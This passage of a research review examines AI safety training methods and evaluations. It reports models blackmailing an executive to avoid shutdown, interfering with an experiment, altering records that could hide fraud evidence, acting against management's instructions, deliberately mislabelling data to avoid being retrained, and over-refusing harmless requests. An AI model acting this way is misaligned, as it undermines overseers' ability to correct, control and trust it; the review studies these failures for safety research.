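| High-level information on the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

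Refusals were very rare. The first row suggests a risk in safe-completion training, whose middle option is high-level guidance. An overview that leaves out every step can still reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism.

The table shows that a judge or a training policy shouldn't treat an answer as safe just because it is general. It doesn't rule out that making an answer more general makes it safer, because the models chose how to answer and may have kept to generalities on the riskiest prompts while answering the mildest ones directly. Developers should probably include more target answers that change the task, like GPT-5's offer of a supplier checklist in place of ignition figures.

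To find out why models gave unsafe answers, the team showed each model the dual-use prompts it had failed on and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had originally given unsafe detail. The question itself may make a model more cautious, so this test probably overstates how often models recognise a risk and still answer unsafely. But if the result holds, teaching GPT-5.4 to recognise more dual-use prompts would fix only some of its failures.

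The unsafe rates may also be too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and Uppaal and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 120 answers from a Llama model. Overall, its harm scores were about as close to the human average as an individual annotator's. But on dual-use prompts, it rated harm 0.71 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale than people did.

### When partial help is dangerous

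Plain refusals are easiest to justify when a small amount of information could contribute to severe harm. A refusal gives the user none of that information, while a partial answer is safe only if the model correctly judges how much to withhold. Several partial answers may also be dangerous together. OpenAI's reward scores one final answer at a time, so it doesn't directly measure what a user could piece together from many requests.

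According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expects people to seek help with severe biological or chemical harm mainly by persistently probing for dual-use content. Its threat model for cyberattacks includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts.

Yuan and colleagues respond that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, so refusing every question on the subject would block much legitimate research and education. A looser refusal rule would let the model answer some dangerous questions in full. Safe-completion training still teaches the model to refuse when a request has no safe part or the user states a harmful purpose. This answers the objection well for single requests, but the experiments don't test whether someone could combine several safe answers into a harmful one.

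The trade-off also isn't always as harsh as that response implies. *RefusalBench*, a test of models on biological research prompts, found nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A model can therefore refuse dangerous requests reliably while rarely refusing clearly harmless research requests, although dual-use prompts remain difficult.

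OpenAI now combines the two approaches. It still trains for safe completions, but it can switch its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to a stricter boundary for users it has flagged as high-risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

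The latest biology results show some cost to harmless users. These are the shares of prompts that the models handled correctly:

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe answer | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe answer | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: no over-refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In biology, unsafe answers to dual-use prompts fell from 8.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.0% with Astra, while over-refusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals, which may be true across all topics combined, even though over-refusal rose in biology.

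Developers also need to check that each new version of a model still refuses the most dangerous requests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside testing organisation SecureBio, describes an early variant of Astra's successor that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio tested this variant with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers turned off, so the results depended on the model's own training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

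## Anthropic's training data for agents: test-like scenarios, reasons and advice

Safe-completion training scores the text a model writes. A model working as an agent can also send emails, move money or change files through tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. Most safety data contains no tool calls, so it teaches a model what to write in response to a harmful request but not how to act.

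Models that refuse a harmful request in writing sometimes still act on it when they have tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The version with tools named particular ones, so the wording may explain some of the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that leading models sometimes refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call.

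Refusal data can still reduce harmful tool calls in some models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none with tool calls. In three of the models, harmful calls to a web-retrieval tool fell by 20 to 62 points, and the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four became less willing or less able to use it for harmless requests. This was a pilot with one training run per model.

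In all these tests, a user asks for something harmful. But an agent can also face a conflict of its own. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive up to 96% of the time. Nobody had asked for blackmail, so the model had no harmful request to refuse. Anthropic calls such harmful actions agentic misalignment.

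*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Claude 4 models' misbehavior in tests to a gap in their alignment data, the vast majority of which was ordinary chat without tools. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

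### Good actions and good reasons

The team first tried training on scenarios much like the test. Each gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Claude generated the scenarios, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well.

The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt, generated new answers, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. In the resulting answers, the model discussed its ethics and values more actively.

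They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on each dataset and measured how often it took a harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Approximate size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
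| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on good actions alone achieved little, even though every example showed the model resisting a temptation close to the one in the test. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use transcripts made it leak information more often, and that filtering the transcripts similarly did little to reduce the leaks.

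Dataset size doesn't explain the benefit of adding reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and repeated some of the measurements.

But at least one answer in the first set also gives a reason, with the model explaining that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The added instruction changed the values the answers expressed as well as how much they explained. The experiment is good evidence that better answers to the same kind of prompt help a great deal, and the reasons are a plausible cause. These reasons were part of the visible answer, unlike the reasoning traces in STAR-1.

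### Advice to a user with a dilemma

In the advice data, the user faces the ethical problem and the model has nothing at stake. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, because people who know the grid should decide. It suggests letting the defences make small, reversible changes immediately, keeping human approval for riskier ones, and looking for ways to speed up that approval.

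Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with reasons, a 28-fold reduction in data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same work, mentions this reduction soon after the 3% result and leaves out the 1% result. Readers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the advice data matched the 30-million-token set, which would be only a tenfold reduction. The introduction to the full post says advice reduced the rate to zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.

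The advice result is stronger evidence of generalisation because the training data is so different from the test. A model trained on thousands of test-like scenarios might learn a narrow rule, such as never using an executive's secrets to avoid a shutdown. It would then pass the test but could still behave badly elsewhere, so training on test-like data makes the test less useful as a warning sign. The advice conversations contain no test-like scenarios, so a model trained on them has to apply something more general.

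A separate assessment, in which an automated auditor looks for many kinds of misaligned behaviour, supports this. According to Anthropic, test-like training did not improve the results. The advice-trained model had the best overall score of the models compared. The company's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

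The advice data also resembles the test more in subject than in form. Generating it starts with telling a model that the concern is an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The model then lists relevant principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and the conversations are based on these principles. The team also tried many versions of its datasets while tracking results on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The separate assessment is therefore better evidence than those results that the training generalised.

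### How much came from better answers

Claude wrote the advice data in several steps. It drafted and revised each prompt, answered it with an added instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Kutasov and colleagues tested what happened without each revision:

| Version of the advice data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| All steps | About 1% |
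| Without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice data barely improved on the original 22%. Conversations about a user's dilemma are therefore not enough, and the answers also have to be very good. Because "good" here means close to the constitution, the experiment can't separate the effect of the answers' general quality from the effect of the particular values they express.

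This also makes the 28-fold saving harder to interpret. The team improved the test-like answers with an added instruction but describes no final rewrite for them. If it had rewritten those answers in the same way, the test-like data might have needed far fewer tokens. Testing this would also help show whether the advice-trained model did better on the separate assessment because of its different prompts or its better answers.

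The published results don't include an over-refusal rate either, so they don't show whether training a model to discuss ethics and defer to humans made it hesitate over harmless tasks.

### Whether the models recognised the test

A model might behave well because it has worked out that a scenario is a test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment evaluation. But the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* omits full results for Anthropic's set of such tests. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

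The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is more direct. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. For Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers turned off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", then ran the blackmail scenario again. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test probably accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, though 7% is far below the highest rate for Opus 4.

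Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. That training may have taught them to recognize a test as well as how to behave in one. Advice conversations seem less likely to teach a model to recognize tests. Turning off the same patterns in the advice-trained model would be a good way to check this.

The original scenarios are now less useful. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), none of the four models tested on the published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios took the harmful action. The paper attributes this to the scenarios having been public for so long that developers' training now covers them. Future studies of training data will need harder scenarios that aren't widely known.

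### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution before teaching them to chat. Claude wrote most of these in the style of ordinary internet text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. The team added fictional stories, not specifically about blackmail, in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its decisions.

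A large set emphasizing such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An earlier mixture of over 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they can't be compared directly with the advice results. On a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers normally continue training after this stage.

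In another experiment, the team kept the harmful user requests in its reinforcement learning chat exercises but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task, yet models improved faster on the agentic misalignment tests. The introduction describes the effect as substantial, while the results section calls it "small but significant". Because the team made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show that the tools were responsible. Still, adding tool descriptions to existing safety data takes little work, and developers could easily test that change on its own.

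### Teaching the specification first

In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can change what a model learns from its later training examples. After pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, they trained models on documents discussing a specification, which describes how a model should behave and why (*Model Spec Midtraining*).

A simple version used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. Both were then fine-tuned on the same examples of the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Because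 the fine-tuning data was identical, the documents must have changed how each model generalized from it.

The researchers then wrote a specification about self-preservation and tested two larger models as company email agents. The fine-tuning examples were short chats without tools. These were the average rates of harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
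| Chat examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The second row is based on the SFT stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Adding the documents improved on it for both models, and neither the documents nor the chat examples alone came close to the combined result. So chat data can improve how an agent acts if the model already knows the principles behind it. However, the specification was written with this kind of failure in mind. It explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and the test involves an AI that may be replaced.

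The documents also reduced the number of chat examples needed to reach a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of answer. That factor doesn't count the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves. With enough examples containing written-out reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions even without the documents. The documents are probably most useful to a developer who has few good examples.

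Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules. They either explained the values behind each rule or added more detailed rules. Both methods reduced harmful actions, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules.

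### Failures that remained

Anthropic applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues reported that these models still took harmful or unauthorised actions in simulations:

- Opus 4.6 interfered with an AI experiment it objected to in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team.
- In a fraud scenario, Opus 4.6 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.8 did so once.
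- Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee raise a confidential safety concern outside the company, after management had told the model to drop the matter.

Because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, the rates don't show how often such failures would happen in real use. Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models.

In the first and third cases, the model had an ethical motive but exceeded its authority when it could have openly declined to help. Training on ethical reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its authority. The report doesn't compare models trained with and without the advice data, so it can't show whether that data made these failures more or less common.

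Another failure could affect safety data. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told in the prompt that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told instead that "compliant" transcripts would be used as the negative examples, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time.

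Anthropic's data pipelines use language models to filter, review and rewrite training examples, so a model that changes its judgements to protect its values could distort the next model's training. A stricter definition of the labels reduced Opus 4.8's error rate to about 7%. Developers can also have people check a sample of the labels, and test whether a model's judgements change when the only difference is what it is told they will be used for.
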